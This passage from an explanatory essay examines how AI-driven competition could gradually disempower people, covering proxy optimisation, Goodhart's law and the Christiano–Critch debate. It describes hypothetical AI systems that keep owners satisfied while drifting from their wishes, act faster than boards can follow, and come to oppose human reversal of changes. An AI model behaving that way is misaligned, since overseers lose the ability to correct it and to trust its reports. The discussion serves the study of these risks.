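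An example with invented figures shows how the first could turn into the second. Suppose people's income doubles from 100 to 200 while the whole economy grows from 150 to 2,000. Their share of the economy falls from two-thirds to a tenth, but they can buy twice as much of anything whose price hasn't changed. But if the price of land rises in line with the economy, it goes up more than thirteenfold, and people can buy about 85% less land than before.

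Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the change with a simple model based on Korinek and Suh's 2024 simulations. As software takes over more tasks, wages rise at first, then collapse before every task is automated. If the model is right, rising wages in the early years would be little reassurance. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets out the economic part of the argument as a flowchart, from widespread AI use through lost jobs to people who can't afford to live. The flowchart shows the order of these events, but not how likely they are.

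### What happens to goals that a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical version of the claim that optimisation sacrifices whatever isn't measured. In its model, a designer cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but all of them use up a shared resource. The designer can include only some of these attributes in the proxy that the software maximises.

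If the software settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the software could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would improve its score, so the state couldn't have been final.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The overall value is A + B + C + D. Users' attention and the space on the screen are limited, so

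A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

The proxy contains only A and B, which are easier to measure. The table follows one possible path, with an assumed starting point and zero as the minimum for each attribute:

| A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Proxy, A + B | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

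The system does some good at first, and anyone who checked it at the second row would have seen only improvement, but by the last row the designer would have been better off without it.

The loss here is limited because no attribute can go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when the loss can be as large as you like, whichever attributes are in the proxy and however the software pursues them. There are two conditions:

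- For any level of overall value, the states that are both possible and at least that good must form a *compact* set. Loosely, this means that if the world changes too far in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

The first condition tends to hold when each extra unit of an attribute adds less value, or uses more resources, than the one before.

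The model assumes that raising any attribute uses up resources. This isn't always true of the broader goals that firms leave out. At Gap, steadier hours came with higher sales, so a system that maximised sales would have tended to provide them if it could detect the effect. Workers' health also supports production as long as production needs workers. Kulveit and colleagues in effect warn that AI could make the assumption true, because anything spent on people is purely a cost to firms that need neither workers nor human customers.

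Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to make the software hold every omitted attribute at its current level, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is difficult because nobody can list everything that matters. The second is to keep changing the proxy so that it always contains the attributes that add the most value for the resources they use. In the table, those are A and B up to the second row, where all four attributes become equally worthwhile and the designer should stop. Using both remedies together leads to the best possible outcome in the model.

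The second remedy works only if the software doesn't waste resources, doesn't stop people from changing the proxy, and gives them time to react before it changes too much. In Critch's story, the companies act too quickly for their boards to follow, so the remedy would fail there.

### When the highest scores mislead

Competition also selects the managers, human or automated, who get the best results. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examine how much a high score reveals about the goal. They write

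M = G + ξ

where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ (xi) the error. Suppose the goal and the error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. As with the packers promoted on one week's counts, half of a high score is then luck on average, so a manager who scores 4 has an expected goal of 2, and one who scores 8 has an expected goal of 4. Among the very highest scorers, the correlation between score and goal does shrink towards zero, but extremely slowly. Choosing the higher score still helps.

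This changes if the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning huge errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the goal can only be between 0 and 1. If the error follows an exponential distribution, the expected goal stops rising beyond a certain score, so stricter selection doesn't help. If the error follows a power law, whose tail is heavier still, the expected goal rises and then falls back to the average for all candidates, so choosing the very top scorer is no better than choosing at random.

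Under a power law, high scores can even go with lower goals. Someone with a low goal needs a larger error to reach a given threshold, and with power-law errors, the larger the error needed, the further it tends to overshoot. For candidates with goal *g* who score at least *m*, the average score is

*m* + (*m* − *g*) / (β − 2)

where a larger β means a thinner tail. With *m* = 10 and β = 5, candidates with the best possible goal of 1 average 13, while those with a goal of 0 average 13.3.

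If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the highest scores are an excellent guide to the goal. This could be true in an industry where the best ideas are worth thousands of times as much as ordinary ones. So we can't conclude from the theorems that selecting firms by profit is harmful unless we know how both the error and the goal are distributed.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that heavy-tailed errors are more likely when an algorithm changes the people or markets it learns from. In a simulation, they drew 100,000 versions of a content recommender and scored them with a test that underestimated how addictive the content was. The test scores correlated at 0.8 with the true scores, but the version with the best test score had a true score of only 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. They don't regard this simple example as compelling evidence that the same happens in practice.

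### Would loyal software let this happen?

Christiano disputed the production web scenario in a long online exchange with Critch. He argued that if each company's software served its shareholders, it would produce efficiently and then let the shareholders decide how to use the proceeds. It would also warn the board long before people ran out of food or oxygen. He concluded that the programs in the scenario must be failing to do what their owners want, so the best way to prevent such an outcome is to learn how to build systems that do. His own 2019 account assumes that people have failed to learn this.

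Critch replied that loyalty is a matter of degree. In his version, an automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the program to carry on without them. Rival boards do the same, and each wishes the others would stop. The program follows its instructions throughout, but its decisions move further from what the board would have chosen.

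Critch also pointed out that small losses compound. If software preserves 99.99% of what people value each time it hands a decision to other software, only 37% remains after 10,000 handovers. This assumes that nobody corrects the losses.

To Christiano, a program that keeps its owners satisfied while drifting away from what they want is a standard example of disloyalty. The two were therefore partly arguing about a word, but they also disagreed about how much it costs a company to keep serving people. The table shows why that matters. It compares a company that gives up some of its growth for this purpose with a rival that starts at the same size and gives up none:

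| Share of growth rate given up | Size relative to rival after rival grows 100-fold | Size relative to rival after rival grows 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% |
| 5% | 79% | 63% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% |

Christiano expects a cost like those in the first two rows, because keeping people safe and comfortable would take only a small part of a much richer economy. Critch agrees that the cost is small in the long run, but thinks it could be much larger early on, when companies have to wait for human approval and can't agree with their rivals to slow down. If a company's software can act in seconds but has to wait a week for the board's approval, the company might well be in the last row. Neither had measurements to settle the question.

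Some broader goals cost nothing on balance, as at Gap, and markets will not necessarily eliminate them. Loyal software would also help boards see what they were giving up. But it wouldn't guarantee that rival boards would agree to slow down, and any such agreement might break competition law.

### Whether people could still intervene

Governments can impose the same rule on every company, so they don't need the boards to agree. Another participant in the exchange argued that a few powerful countries already regulate companies for reasons far less serious than extinction, and that their leaders would want to survive too. If honest AI advisers told them what was coming, they could act together, much as they have avoided nuclear war.

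Critch's third version, in which countries compete to attract automated companies, is a partial answer to this. How well that answer works depends on the kind of rule. When China told food delivery platforms not to use the strictest algorithm, the platforms could not escape the rule by moving abroad, because their customers were in China. A company that makes machine parts for other automated companies could escape a rule more easily by moving, unless countries also applied their rules to imports.

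Customers can influence a company only while it needs their money. Owners keep their legal rights for longer, but need somebody to enforce them. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano accepted that people could eventually become unable to reverse the changes, because by then nearly everyone "doing anything in the world" would be an AI system that opposed reversing them.

Critics of the idea of gradual disempowerment doubt that the process would get that far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, and finds that both assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power.

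The assumption is open to question because AI development depends on the society it would disrupt. It needs chip factories, electricity, investors and public consent. If automation cut wages before companies had found other customers, sales would fall, leaving less money to develop better AI. Mass unemployment might also lead voters to demand a halt. Either could interrupt the process while people could still change course.

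This objection is stronger against absolute disempowerment, where people become poor, than against relative disempowerment. If governments or share ownership kept incomes high, people would still buy things, companies would still invest in AI, and voters would have less reason to object. Some automated companies might also survive an economic crisis and then face fewer human-run rivals.

Labour's share of national income is a partial test of the account given by Kulveit and colleagues. The figures they cite put this share near 60% in the United States for more than a century, through earlier waves of automation. A long fall would support their account even if wages were still rising, but it wouldn't show that people had lost control of the companies.
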